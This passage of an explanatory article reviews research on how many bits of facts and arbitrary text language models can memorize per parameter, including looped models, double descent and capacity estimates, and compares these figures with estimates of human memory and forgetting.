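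Another 2024 estimate, by Lu and colleagues, is far less optimistic. They found that the number of facts a model can memorize grows in proportion to its size. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, they estimated that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Allen-Zhu and Li measured 1 bit per parameter for 100 exposures. At that rate, the model would hold a trillion bits, about 70 times the 14 billion they allow for Wikipedia and the textbooks. The conversion is rough because Lu and colleagues counted facts, not bits. Wikidata also lists many things that no textbook mentions, so the size of model needed to store human knowledge depends heavily on which facts are counted.

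The model would also need about 1,000 exposures to each fact and little junk in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li's largest model had about half a billion parameters, so the claim depends on the same ratio holding for a model 14 times larger. When they published the work at a conference in 2025, they left the comparison with Wikipedia out of the abstract.

### Models that reuse their layers

If capacity depends on the number of parameters, using the same parameters more than once shouldn't increase it. Looped models can test this because they run the same block of layers several times before predicting a token, which adds computation without adding parameters.

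Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, repeated the biography experiment with models of 1 million to 40 million parameters. Some ran their layers once and others four times. After 1,000 exposures, both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter.

Looping did help the models use what they had stored. One task was to work out arithmetic expressions in a single step, with every result reduced to its remainder after division by 23. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. All its models except the first have only two or three layers' worth of parameters.

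| Model | Up to 10 operations | Up to 16 | Up to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 different layers, run once | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
| 2 layers, run once | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 layers, run six times | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 layers, run once | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 layers, run four times | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |

Looped models also needed fewer examples to learn to answer questions that combine three stored facts, such as who taught the instructor of someone's teacher. Zhu, Wang and colleagues then trained two large looped models, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, that matched ordinary models about three times their size on most standard tests. The extra loops helped much more with reasoning questions than with factual ones, so matching a larger model's test scores doesn't prove that a looped model holds as many facts.

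Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *The 4th Dimension for Scaling Model Size*, where they call reusing layers "virtual logical depth". They trained models with 5 million and 20 million parameters to memorize 640,000 random numbers, and found that running the layers two or three times left storage almost unchanged. This evidence is weaker, partly because the numbers contain only 10 million bits, which at 2 bits per parameter would fill the smaller model but only a quarter of the larger one. The researchers also measured how confident the models' predictions were instead of how much probability the correct number received, so a model that was confidently wrong would have scored as well as one that had memorized the numbers.

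Even if loops don't add facts, they may change when a stored fact becomes available. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained small decoders to read biographical facts from a model's internal state after each loop. They measured the readable information in bits, as the entropy of an attribute minus the decoder's loss. In models that ran eight loops, the decoders could read 95% of the final amount about halfway through when the model had learned facts about 20,000 people, but only after 84% of the loops when it had learned facts about 100,000. The final amounts in the two cases differed by less than 0.01 bits per attribute.

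When Massoli and colleagues trained models to give the answer after every loop, nearly all the information could be read out after the first loop. Without this training, the later loops had been needed to make stored facts accessible. The experiment doesn't test the limit of storage, because at 2 bits per parameter, the facts about even 100,000 people would fill only about half the capacity of a model this size.

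A model may also recall facts only when it runs the number of loops it was trained with. In *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage*, Piterbarg, McLeish and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million parameters on invented biographies. Models trained with exactly four loops learned quickly, but their recall collapsed when they ran many more. A short final phase of training with between 1 and 16 loops let the models recall nearly everything with up to 64 loops. Piterbarg and colleagues note that they compared how fast models learn facts, not how many they can eventually store.

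Evidence from ordinary text is less clear-cut. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 models on educational web pages to measure how many different blocks of layers one repeated block is worth. They assumed that a block run r times is worth r^φ separate blocks, so repetition adds nothing if φ is 0 and is as good as adding new blocks if φ is 1. On factual questions the models had to answer from memory, φ was 0.58, so a block run four times was worth about 2.2 blocks.

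This result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that loops add no storage, because Schwethelm and colleagues measured the loss on the answers, which also depends on how well a model understands the question and retrieves the fact. Their models had also seen most facts far fewer than 1,000 times, so a design that learns faster would do better even with the same capacity. Among models using the same amount of compute, the ordinary ones, which had more parameters, did best on these questions at every level tested.

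*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) found that loops mainly improved mathematical reasoning. It also found that adding memory banks, which are extra parameters that a model can look things up in, helped restore performance on commonsense questions.

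## How many bits of arbitrary text can a model memorize?

Besides facts, a model may store exact wording, typing errors, addresses and odd strings of characters from the web pages it is trained on. Morris and colleagues trained models on completely arbitrary data and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter, nearly twice what Allen-Zhu and Li measured for invented biographies. Morris's team then trained similar models on web pages to find out how much a model stores about particular texts when it can also learn the general patterns of English.

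### Memorization and general knowledge

To separate memorization from general skill at predicting text, Morris and colleagues compress each text with both the trained model and a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of that kind of text. Someone who has both models can use whichever gives the shorter codelength, so having the trained model as well as the reference model saves:

unintended memorization = codelength under the reference model − the shorter of the two codelengths

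Suppose the reference model needs 250 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 190. The 60-bit difference counts as unintended memorization. If the trained model needed 270 bits, the count would be zero.

The count depends on the reference model. A better one might need only 220 bits for the same passage, which would cut the count from 60 bits to 30 without any change in the trained model. With a weak reference model, the count would include ordinary knowledge of English, and with one that had memorized the passage, it would miss the trained model's memorization.

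Morris and colleagues define total memorization as the mutual information between a trained model and its training data. Unintended memorization is the part that would still be new to someone who already knew the true source of the data, and generalization is the rest. Nobody can write down the true source of English text, so in practice a reference model has to take its place.

The random 64-token sequences in the main experiment solve this problem because their source is fully known. Nothing about one sequence helps predict another, so every bit the trained model saves must come from memory.

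### Filling models with random tokens

Morris and colleagues trained models of the GPT-2 design, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, for a million steps each. They repeated this with larger and larger datasets and added up the bits that each model saved. When the dataset was small, the model memorized almost all of it, so the stored bits rose in step with the size of the dataset. Beyond a certain size, the total leveled off. The results roughly follow a simple rule:

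stored bits = 3.64 × parameters, or all the bits in the dataset if that is less

For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters leveled off at 25.1 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences of 704 bits. Given 360,000 sequences, it could store only about 70 bits of each on average. That would be enough to distinguish most of them from new sequences, but far too little to reproduce them.

The preprint also gives this model's capacity as "23.9 MB", which appears to mean megabits. If a megabit is 2²⁰ bits, 25.1 million bits is 23.9 megabits, or about 3 megabytes. A model that held 23.9 megabytes would store about 28 bits in each 16-bit parameter, which is impossible.

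As with the names in the biographies, even perfect memory doesn't reduce a sequence's codelength to zero. With 36,000 equally likely sequences, identifying which one comes next takes about 15 bits, so the model can save at most 689 of the 704 bits.

The figure of 3.64 is the slope of a line fitted to the capacities of models of different sizes. Dividing each model's capacity by its parameter count and averaging the results gives 3.51 for models trained with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 for those trained with 32-bit parameters. Morris and colleagues checked the fit by changing the sequence length and vocabulary size. The line's predictions of how much the models would memorize were off by about 2% on average.

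The plateau shows the most that this training procedure could store, which is a lower bound on what the models could hold. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps and may never find the values that store the most. Each sequence must also appear enough times for the model to memorize it. Each step used 2,048 sequences, so a full run included about 2 billion, counting repeats. A model with 20 million parameters can hold about 103,000 sequences. In a dataset of that size, each sequence would appear about 20,000 times, but in a dataset of 8 million, each would appear only about 250 times. Morris and colleagues expected that models trained on their largest datasets would have stored more with further training.

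### Memorizing real text

In their second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues used FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They cut the pages into 64-token passages and removed duplicates, since a repeated passage would get extra exposures. They trained models on increasing numbers of passages and compared them with two kinds of reference model. One had the same number of parameters as the model under study but more training data. The other, the "oracle", was a larger model that predicted the text better.

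Unintended memorization measured against the oracle first rose as the dataset grew, then fell. A small model trained on a few thousand passages could predict them better than the oracle did. With much more data, it could store only a little about each passage and predicted most of them worse than the oracle did. The amount memorized per passage, measured against the same-size reference, fell as the dataset grew and rose with the size of the model.

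Morris and colleagues interpret the fall as a shift from memorizing individual passages to learning general patterns. They are probably right, but the fall doesn't mean that the parameters hold fewer bits overall, because the measure excludes any information that the reference model also contains. If a model replaces the exact wording of one passage with a spelling rule that helps with thousands, its unintended memorization falls even though it uses its parameters just as fully. Where the fall begins also depends on how good the reference model is, so the text experiments don't give a single number like 3.6.

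The passages that the models memorized most tended to contain rare words. Most of the dataset was in English, but many of these passages were in other languages, such as Japanese. A reference model that is good mainly at English predicts Japanese poorly, so the trained model has more to memorize. A few unusual passages can therefore account for much of the total, even if the average amount memorized per passage is small.

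### Double descent

The loss on new text gives separate evidence of when a model reaches its capacity, because measuring it doesn't require a reference model. Morris and colleagues found that this loss rose to a peak as the training dataset grew, then fell, although one would expect more data to improve the model's predictions throughout. The peak came where the number of bits in the training data roughly matched the model's capacity, as estimated from random tokens. Researchers call this pattern double descent because a full curve can fall, rise to a peak and fall again.

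Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with enough capacity can memorize each example separately. Once it runs out of capacity, it has to save space by storing what the examples have in common, which helps it predict new text. Near the peak, it has just enough capacity to memorize everything, so little is left for general patterns.

At about 1 bit per character and 4 characters per token, a 64-token passage contains roughly 250 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 20 million parameters would be full after about 300,000 such passages. Large commercial models are trained on far more text than they could memorize. Fifteen trillion tokens contain about 60 trillion bits, roughly 2,000 times what a model with 8 billion parameters could hold.

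The abstract of the 2025 preprint described the change at full capacity as the beginning of "grokking". That word usually means that a model gets its training examples right early in training but gets new ones right only much later. ICML's conference program, *Oral 6A LLMs*, lists a revised version titled *How much can language models memorize?* for July 9, 2026. The new abstract omits the word "grokking" but keeps the estimate of 3.6 bits and still describes unintended memorization as falling once capacity is full.

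Models can also generalize before they reach their memorization capacity. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where every number is replaced by its remainder after dividing by a chosen prime. With the prime 7, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. They trained each model on half of all possible problems and tested it on the other half.

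Some of the smaller models learned the rule without delay, even though they had room to memorize all the training answers. To find out why, Song and Ye timed how long models of each size took to memorize random answers containing the same number of bits. These smaller models learned the rule faster than they memorized the random answers. Larger models memorized faster, and above a certain size they memorized the training problems first and learned the rule later. Across ten primes, the size at which the two times were equal correlated closely with the size at which the delay began, but was typically about 48% larger.

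Running out of room to memorize may still push a model toward general patterns, as Morris and colleagues suggest, but a model can learn them without running out. Lack of room could matter more for text than for division, because English has no single short rule that covers every case, as division does.

### Lower estimates from other experiments

Other researchers have also trained models on random data and got between 0.5 and 2.2 bits per parameter.

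Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could correctly answer every question about a set of random facts. Each fact has the form (Paris, capital of, France), but with the last item picked at random. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on strings of 100 random binary digits. Song and Ye needed a capacity figure for their timing experiments, so they trained models to give the randomly assigned answer to each string of four tokens.

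*Local Redundancy* (Cheng, 2026) studies plasticity, which is how easily a network can still learn new tasks. As part of this work, Cheng trained two networks on random data until they stopped improving. One was a transformer for predicting time series, such as hourly temperature readings. The other was a vision network that had to memorize random labels for pictures of overlapping colored shapes.

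| Source | What the model memorized | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, 32-bit parameters | 3.83 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, 16-bit parameters | 3.51 |
| Basareh and colleagues | At least 1,560 random facts | 2.04–2.19 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 2 |
| Cheng | Random time series | 1.7 |
| Cheng | Random labels for pictures | 1.0 |
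| Nguyen and colleagues | Binary strings, 12 layers | About 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers | 0.78 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Binary strings, 1 layer | About 0.5 |

Parameter precision explains very little of this spread. When Morris and colleagues doubled it from 16 to 32 bits, the average they measured rose by only 9%. Song and Ye used 32-bit parameters and got one of the lowest figures, while the biography models still stored 2 bits per parameter with their parameters rounded to 8 bits.

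Training methods matter more. Song and Ye used two techniques that discourage memorization. Dropout randomly switched off a fifth of certain signals inside the network during training, and weight decay shrank every parameter by 0.1% at each step. Without updates from the training data to offset the decay, a parameter would lose half its value in about 700 steps. These settings suited the study of grokking, but a model that has to keep relearning what it memorized will probably store less.

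Their models were also tiny, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. A straight line fitted to the six sizes gives 0.78 bits per parameter plus a fixed 625 bits, and a line forced through zero gives 0.83 bits per parameter. Song and Ye present the figure as a way to compare their own models and say it is not an upper limit for the design.

They also found that memorizing gets much slower as a model fills up. If f is the size of the dataset as a fraction of the model's estimated capacity, the number of passes through the data needed for 99% accuracy was roughly:

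passes = 12 × e^(11.1f)

A dataset that fills a tenth of the model's capacity takes about 37 passes, one that fills a quarter takes about 190, and one that fills half takes about 3,100. The formula applies only up to about half the capacity, and dropout makes the times longer. Because the number of passes rises so steeply, an experiment with a fixed training budget can easily stop before a model is full.

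The figures of Nguyen and colleagues would probably also have been higher with longer training, since the loss was still falling when training ended. They used some strings far more often than others, as in natural text, where a few words are very common and most are rare. Over a full run, a 12-layer model was trained on the most common string about 4 million times, the 10,000th about 420 times and the 100,000th only about 42 times.

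The counting method is also approximate. It counted a string as memorized, and as 100 stored bits, once the model predicted 90% of its digits correctly, even though accuracy of exactly 90% requires storing only about 53 bits. But it gave no credit for strings below the cutoff, even when the model had stored something about them. These errors work in opposite directions, and the published figures don't show which is larger.

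Cheng's figures come from different kinds of network and data. In the time-series experiment, the model predicts numbers, so how many bits it memorizes depends on how accurately it predicts them. If σ² is the variance of the random targets and D is the model's average squared error, each number contributes ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits. For example, an error of one sixteenth of the variance corresponds to 2 bits per number.

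The vision network may have stored less because it had to tell similar-looking random pictures apart before it could label them correctly, but Cheng didn't test this. Cheng mainly wanted to check that memorization increased smoothly early in training. Cheng notes that 16-bit parameters could hold far more than 1 or 2 bits each, and suggests looking for synthetic data that would get the networks to store more.

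### Learning to memorize

The number of exposures a model needs to memorize a string also depends on the model's earlier training. Nguyen and colleagues found that models memorized random strings faster as training went on, an effect they call meta-memorization. For the 12-layer models, a string that was ten times rarer needed only about a fifth as many exposures, because most of them came later in training, when the model was better at memorizing.

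They tested it by replacing all the strings with new ones partway through training. Accuracy fell to chance, because memories of the old strings didn't help with the new ones, but then rose much faster than it had at the start. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new 100-digit strings after a single exposure.

By the end of training, the one-layer models had forgotten the original strings. But when Nguyen and colleagues put back the MLP weights saved before the switch and kept the new attention weights, the models recalled the original strings better than chance. It seems the MLP layers had stored the particular strings, while the attention layers had learned a general way to tell strings apart that worked for both sets.

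This makes the number of exposures an imperfect way to compare experiments. A model trained from scratch uses some of its early exposures to learn how to memorize, while a model with more practice may store the same string after one exposure. But faster memorization doesn't by itself increase capacity. The models lost the old strings as they learned the new ones.

### Does capacity grow exponentially?

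Basareh and colleagues report that the number of facts a transformer can memorize grows exponentially with its width, which is the number of values it uses to represent each token. This seems to conflict with a fixed number of bits per parameter. They trained models on between 45 and 49,920 random facts, with up to 40,000 exposures to each fact, and fitted the narrowest width d that could memorize N facts:

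d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

By this formula, a 32-fold increase in facts, from 1,560 to 49,920, requires only about twice the width. Statistical tests rejected the other formulas tried, but ruled out a power law only with the largest datasets.

The number of parameters depends on the number of entities, such as people or places, as well as the model's width. The largest dataset had 16,640 entities, and each had its own row of d numbers in the embedding table, where d is the width. At a width of 19, the attention and MLP layers, with their normalization, had only 4,617 parameters. Storing all 700,000 bits of facts in those layers would require about 152 bits per parameter, far more than the number format allows. The table had another 316,000 parameters, so the model as a whole stored about 2.2 bits per parameter.

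Adding facts to these datasets also meant adding entities, so the table grew almost in proportion to the number of facts. By this count, bits per parameter rose from 0.72 for the smallest dataset to a little over 2, then leveled off. This supports a roughly constant capacity per parameter once the dataset is large enough.

Another test supports this reading. Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but varied the number of entities and relations, such as "capital of". With fewer entities, the table had fewer rows, and the model had to be much wider. The table below gives the widths they found, along with other figures calculated from their formula for the number of parameters.

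| Entities | Relations | Width needed | Parameters | Bits of facts | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,216 | 1 | 6 | 55,800 | 121,000 | 2.2 |
| 144 | 64 | 46.3 | 36,100 | 66,100 | 1.8 |
| 96 | 96 | 45 | 33,600 | 60,700 | 1.8 |

Width changed almost eightfold, but bits per parameter changed by only about a fifth, so the total number of parameters is a much better guide to capacity than width alone.

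The study also shows that a measurement can depend heavily on tuning. When Basareh and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate and batch size, as they say Morris and colleagues did, the models had to be much wider for large datasets. Further tuning, including how quickly the learning rate fell and the strength of the weight decay, reduced the width they needed. It also helped the models use patterns in the facts. For example, if one person is another's sibling, the reverse is also true, so a model that uses this rule has only half as many sibling facts to store. The models needed less width for facts with such patterns only after the full tuning.

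### Why 2 and 3.6 are compatible

Training length could explain part of the gap between biographies and random tokens. The biography models were trained on each fact 1,000 times, while Morris and colleagues trained their models about 20,000 times or more on datasets just large enough to fill them. In the biography experiments, going from 100 exposures to 1,000 doubled the stored bits, so further training might have added more.

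But longer training can't easily explain the whole gap. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures, tuned the training much more thoroughly and still got no more than 2.2 bits per parameter for random facts. Differences in how the teams counted parameters don't explain it either, since both Allen-Zhu and Li and Morris and colleagues counted the parameters for the tokens their data used.

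The kind of data probably matters too. A random 64-token sequence always comes in the same order, and the model can use all the earlier tokens to predict the next one. The first few are usually enough to identify the sequence. A model that stores facts has to find a particular item from a name and a relation, and most of the parameters in the models Basareh and colleagues trained belonged to individual entities. That may make it harder to spread the facts evenly over the parameters. Nobody has trained the same model on both kinds of data with equal tuning and exposures, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

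The two figures don't contradict each other, because both are lower bounds. Two bits per parameter is a reasonable estimate for well-learned facts, and 3.6 for arbitrary strings after very long training. Applying either figure to a commercial model means assuming that it holds at far larger sizes, since the largest model in the random-token experiments had only 20 million parameters.

The only certain maximum is the size of the parameters, such as 16 bits each in a 16-bit model. In principle, some transformers can memorize facts with far fewer parameters than these experiments needed. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that the number of parameters needs to grow only with about the square root of the number of facts. A million random yes-or-no facts would then need a few thousand parameters, or perhaps more, depending on factors the proof leaves open. With only a few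 thousand, each parameter would have to store hundreds of bits, which would require much more precise numbers than real models use.

A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters can store at most 112 billion bits. It would store about 25 billion at 3.6 bits per parameter and 14 billion at 2. The true limit for a trainable model is below that maximum, but no experiment has found it yet.

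## How do people and models compare on one scale?

The table compares the main figures for people and models and labels each as content (what is stored now), capacity (the most that could be stored) or hardware (the size of the parts). The last column divides each figure by one billion bits, Landauer's estimate of how much an adult remembers.

| What the figure counts | Kind of figure | Bits | Compared with Landauer's estimate |
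|---|---|---|---|
| A person's knowledge of English (corrected) | Content | 24.5 million | 0.02 |
| Everything an adult remembers | Content | 1 billion | 1 |
| A waking life at 10 bits a second | Content (upper limit) | 15 billion | 15 |
| 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits each | Hardware | 470 trillion | 470,000 |
| 7 billion parameters, facts at 2 bits each | Capacity | 14 billion | 14 |
| 7 billion parameters, random text at 3.6 bits each | Capacity | 25 billion | 25 |
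| 7 billion parameters, 16-bit format | Hardware | 112 billion | 112 |
| 1 trillion parameters, facts at 2 bits each | Capacity | 2 trillion | 2,000 |
| 1 trillion parameters, random text at 3.6 bits each | Capacity | 3.6 trillion | 3,600 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 16-bit format | Hardware | 16 trillion | 16,000 |

The table leaves out how much a large model stores, because nobody has measured it, and how much a person can store, because the memory experiments never found a limit.

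### Converting between the figures

A billion bits would fill 500 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter, or about 280 million at the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues measured. In a 16-bit format, a model in that range takes up between 0.6 and 1 gigabyte, which fits easily on a phone.

A model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 times Landauer's figure, but he aimed only to be right within a factor of ten. Such a model's capacity for facts is slightly below the ceiling of 15 billion bits for a waking life. For a model with a trillion parameters, the gap is too large for these uncertainties to explain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* combines the two measurements into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which gives a model of that size two to four thousand times Landauer's figure. Even the low end, 2 trillion bits, is more than 130 times the ceiling for a person.

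A trained model may store much less than its capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only 0.05 to 0.8 bits of useful facts per parameter when most of the training text was junk. If those rates held for larger models, one with 7 billion parameters would store 350 million to 5.6 billion bits of useful facts, which is between about a third and almost six times what a person remembers. A model with a trillion parameters would store 50 to 800 times what a person remembers.

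A billion bits spread over the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses is 0.00001 bits per synapse. A parameter that stores 2 bits holds 200,000 times as much, but this ratio compares what the brain has stored with what the model can store. A synapse's size alone could encode 4.7 bits, more than Morris and colleagues got a parameter to store.

### Hinton's claim

The best-known comparison comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In an interview with CBS News (2023), *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI*, he said the largest chatbots have about a trillion connections and the human brain has about 100 trillion. Yet he said a chatbot "knows far more than you do in your hundred trillion connections", which suggested to him that it has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".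 Earlier that year, Fortune (2023) reported his view that GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, knows "hundreds of times more" than any one person.

His connection counts are reasonable. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4, but if it has a trillion parameters, the brain has between 10 and 1,000 times as many synapses, depending on which estimate of the brain's synapses is right.

A model could also plausibly store hundreds of times more than a person. To hold 300 times Landauer's estimate of a billion bits, a model with a trillion parameters would need to store only 0.3 bits per parameter. That is well below the 2 bits per parameter that small models can store, and within the range that Allen-Zhu and Li found for models trained on text full of junk.

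The figures give much less support to his conclusion about learning. People store little per synapse partly because they take in so little information. Even the upper limit of 15 billion bits is only 0.00015 bits per synapse, so a brain that learned perfectly would still store far less knowledge per connection than a model.

Models take in far more text than people do. A person who read at 238 words a minute for every waking minute of 70 years would read about 5.8 billion words. One 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is roughly 2,000 times as many. Hinton was also more cautious when the interviewer asked him directly whether AI systems learn better than people, and said he thought they may. To find out which learns better, researchers have to give people and models the same amount of experience and see what each retains.

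### Sentences

Orhan's 2023 experiment on sentence memory was an early attempt to compare people and models on one scale. It tested 19 language models, with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters, on sentences from blog posts too recent to be in their training data. After seeing the sentences once, all 19 models beat the 88% that Shepard's human subjects had scored.

The models also did well when the unstudied sentence was a paraphrase of the studied one, or differed from it by one word, such as "duty" for "obligation", so they must have stored some of the exact wording. In another test, after one exposure to a string of random words, a model gave that string a higher probability than a new, ordinary English sentence.

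These scores require few bits. By the formula for forced choices, a score of 88% requires storing at least 2.1 bits per sentence, and 99% requires at least 5.6. Orhan also did about 20,000 training runs to find the settings that produced the best memory, an advantage that Shepard's participants didn't have.

One exposure has a much weaker effect in ordinary training. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, reran the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and added one document from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data. They compared the resulting model with the original, which had trained on the same data without the added documents.

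Their main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the model saw the added document once and had never seen it before. They report the chance that a randomly chosen old document scores higher than a random new one, which is equivalent to a forced-choice score. When documents were scored only by the probability the model gave them, the result was 51.9%, barely better than guessing. Some documents are easier to predict than others, whether or not the model has seen them. When documents were scored by how much their probability had risen compared with the twin's, the result was 76.7%. Within the matched pairs, the added document had the larger rise 85.4% of the time.

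That last score is close to the 88% that people achieved with sentences, but the tasks were very different. Many of the documents were whole scientific papers, and the model often trained on billions more words between seeing a document and being tested on it.

### Pictures

People did better than models in an earlier experiment on pictures. *Can deep learning match the efficiency of human visual long-term memory* (Orhan, 2022) used the pictures of 2,500 objects that Brady and colleagues had shown to adults. The main model had 77 million parameters and predicted pictures one pixel at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens. Orhan first trained some copies on over a million photographs and others on video from cameras worn by three babies.

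After one exposure to the 2,500 objects, even these models scored close to chance. They needed about ten exposures to match people's scores after one, and models with no earlier training needed dozens. The table compares the adults with the model trained on the babies' video.

| Foil | Adults after one exposure | Model after ten exposures |
|---|---|---|
| New kind of object | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Another object of the same kind | 87.6% | 96% |
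| Same object in another state or pose | 87.2% | 96.5% |

Surprisingly, the model did best when the foil was most like the studied picture. Orhan left this unexplained, but the scoring method may be responsible. It counted whichever picture had the higher probability under the model as the model's choice, and a plain picture is easier to predict than a cluttered one. On photographs, the model's codelength was about 2.1 bits per pixel, or 8,600 bits for a picture of 64 × 64 pixels. One exposure might shorten that by a few dozen bits, while the codelengths of two unrelated pictures could differ by thousands. Those of two pictures of the same teacup would differ much less, so the effect of studying one would be easier to detect.

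If this explanation is right, the scores understate how much the models remembered after one exposure. Subtracting the codelength each picture had before training, as Banaei and colleagues did with their twin, would test this explanation.

Orhan also estimated how large a model would need to be to match people after one exposure. A model four times larger scored 53.2% instead of 51.4%, and extending that trend gave an estimate of about 10¹⁹ parameters. But each score had a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, more than the difference between them, so the trend could easily be due to chance and the estimate is unreliable.

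A program that stores pictures in a separate list can match people's memory for them after one look. In *Neural Encoding for Image Recall*, Foussereau and Dumas (2024) used a vision network called CLIP to turn each picture into 768 numbers, which they kept in such a list. To decide whether it had seen a picture before, the program looked for the nearest entry. With some noise added to the pictures before storage, it chose correctly for about 97% of photographs but only 52% of close-ups of materials such as cork and linen. People also find meaningless pictures hard to remember.

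At 16 bits per number, this list takes about 12,000 bits per picture. A memory could reach the adults' 92.5% with as few as 2.7 bits per picture, so two memories with similar scores can differ in size by a factor of thousands.

People's choices also seem to depend on what pictures mean. *A Computational Model of Continuous Recognition Memory for Natural Images* (2026) predicted which pictures people would recognize most accurately when it compared the pictures' meaning, and less accurately when it compared simpler features of their appearance. People also find an object harder to recognize after seeing many others of the same kind, but Orhan's models showed no clear effect.

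Ghosh, Goswami and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could answer questions about pictures from memory in *The Percept-V Challenge*. They trained it to give a text label for each picture, then removed the pictures and asked questions using only the labels. It answered 1.23% of the questions correctly. This is weak evidence about storage, because the model could learn to label a picture from a few distinctive features and had no practice at going from the label back to the picture.

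### What one exposure leaves behind, in bits

The results of Banaei and colleagues allow a rough comparison between models and people in bits. One exposure shortened a document's codelength by an average of 0.032 bits per token by the end of training, or 32 bits per 1,000 tokens. An adult reads 1,000 tokens, or about 800 words, in about 3.4 minutes. At Landauer's rate of 2 bits a second, the adult would retain about 400 bits, more than 12 times the model's 32.

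For scientific papers, the saving grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures, reaching 230 bits per 1,000 tokens after eight and 473 after sixteen. By this estimate, the model needs between eight and sixteen exposures to store as much as a person retains from one reading. That is similar to Orhan's result for pictures, though the agreement may be a coincidence.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Landauer's rate comes from tests given minutes to days after learning, while the model had often trained on billions of other words between learning and testing. Codelength also counts memory for exact wording, which most tests for people don't. Training settings make a large difference too, as Orhan's much stronger results with sentences show.

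People don't always learn quickly, either. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) analyzed parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler may learn "ibex" after hearing it a few times.

In Frank's model of vocabulary growth, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to age raised to the power κ. If each hour of hearing language counted the same, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. The estimates for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at 10.6, doubling age multiplies the odds by about 1,550.

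Frank also trained language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The models' values of κ stayed around 1. The comparison isn't perfect, because children's brains and their ability to speak also develop over those years. Models can also speed up on some material, as Nguyen and colleagues' models did when memorizing random strings. Still, a fair comparison has to take into account that an adult who learns a fact from one reading has had decades of practice.

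### How fast later training overwrites memories

Orhan tested retention by training a model with 6 billion parameters on the sentences three times and then on news articles. The model's recall fell steeply over about the first ten updates, then much more slowly. Even after 100,000 updates, it could still recall some of the sentences almost perfectly. Orhan compares this with studies of people, who also forget quickly at first but keep some memories for decades.

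Banaei and colleagues found slower forgetting in ordinary training. They tested the model every 1,000 updates and compared each document's remaining effect with its highest measured effect.

| Updates since the exposure | Words of other text | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 | 1.7–3.4 billion | 68% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 6.7–10 billion | 39% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 20–27 billion | 19% |

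The true shares are somewhat lower, because the model had already forgotten some of what it learned before the first test. Even so, it kept over a third of the effect after more text than a person could read in a lifetime. This forgetting can count as fast or slow, depending on whether you measure by words or by time.

More exposures don't prevent forgetting. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorization, was tested on passages that appeared 256 times in training. The models' memory of these passages peaked when the repetitions ended and then declined.

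A model can also fail to answer questions about a fact that it still partly stores. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they taught each fact by repeating the same statement, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts after learning all twenty. With 24 varied examples per fact, it could answer 46%.

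In 54 cases where the repeated statements had left the model unable to answer any question about a fact, typically 69% of the original rise in the log-probability of the fact's statement remained. Counting only correct answers would have missed all of that remaining rise, just as recall tests miss pictures that people can still recognize.

Some studies test models' memory without changing their parameters. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) put the list to be remembered in the prompt. The models made some human-like errors, such as "remembering" a word that was related to the list but not on it. But they could still refer to the list during the test, so the results don't measure how much the models store in their parameters.

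### Different kinds of knowledge

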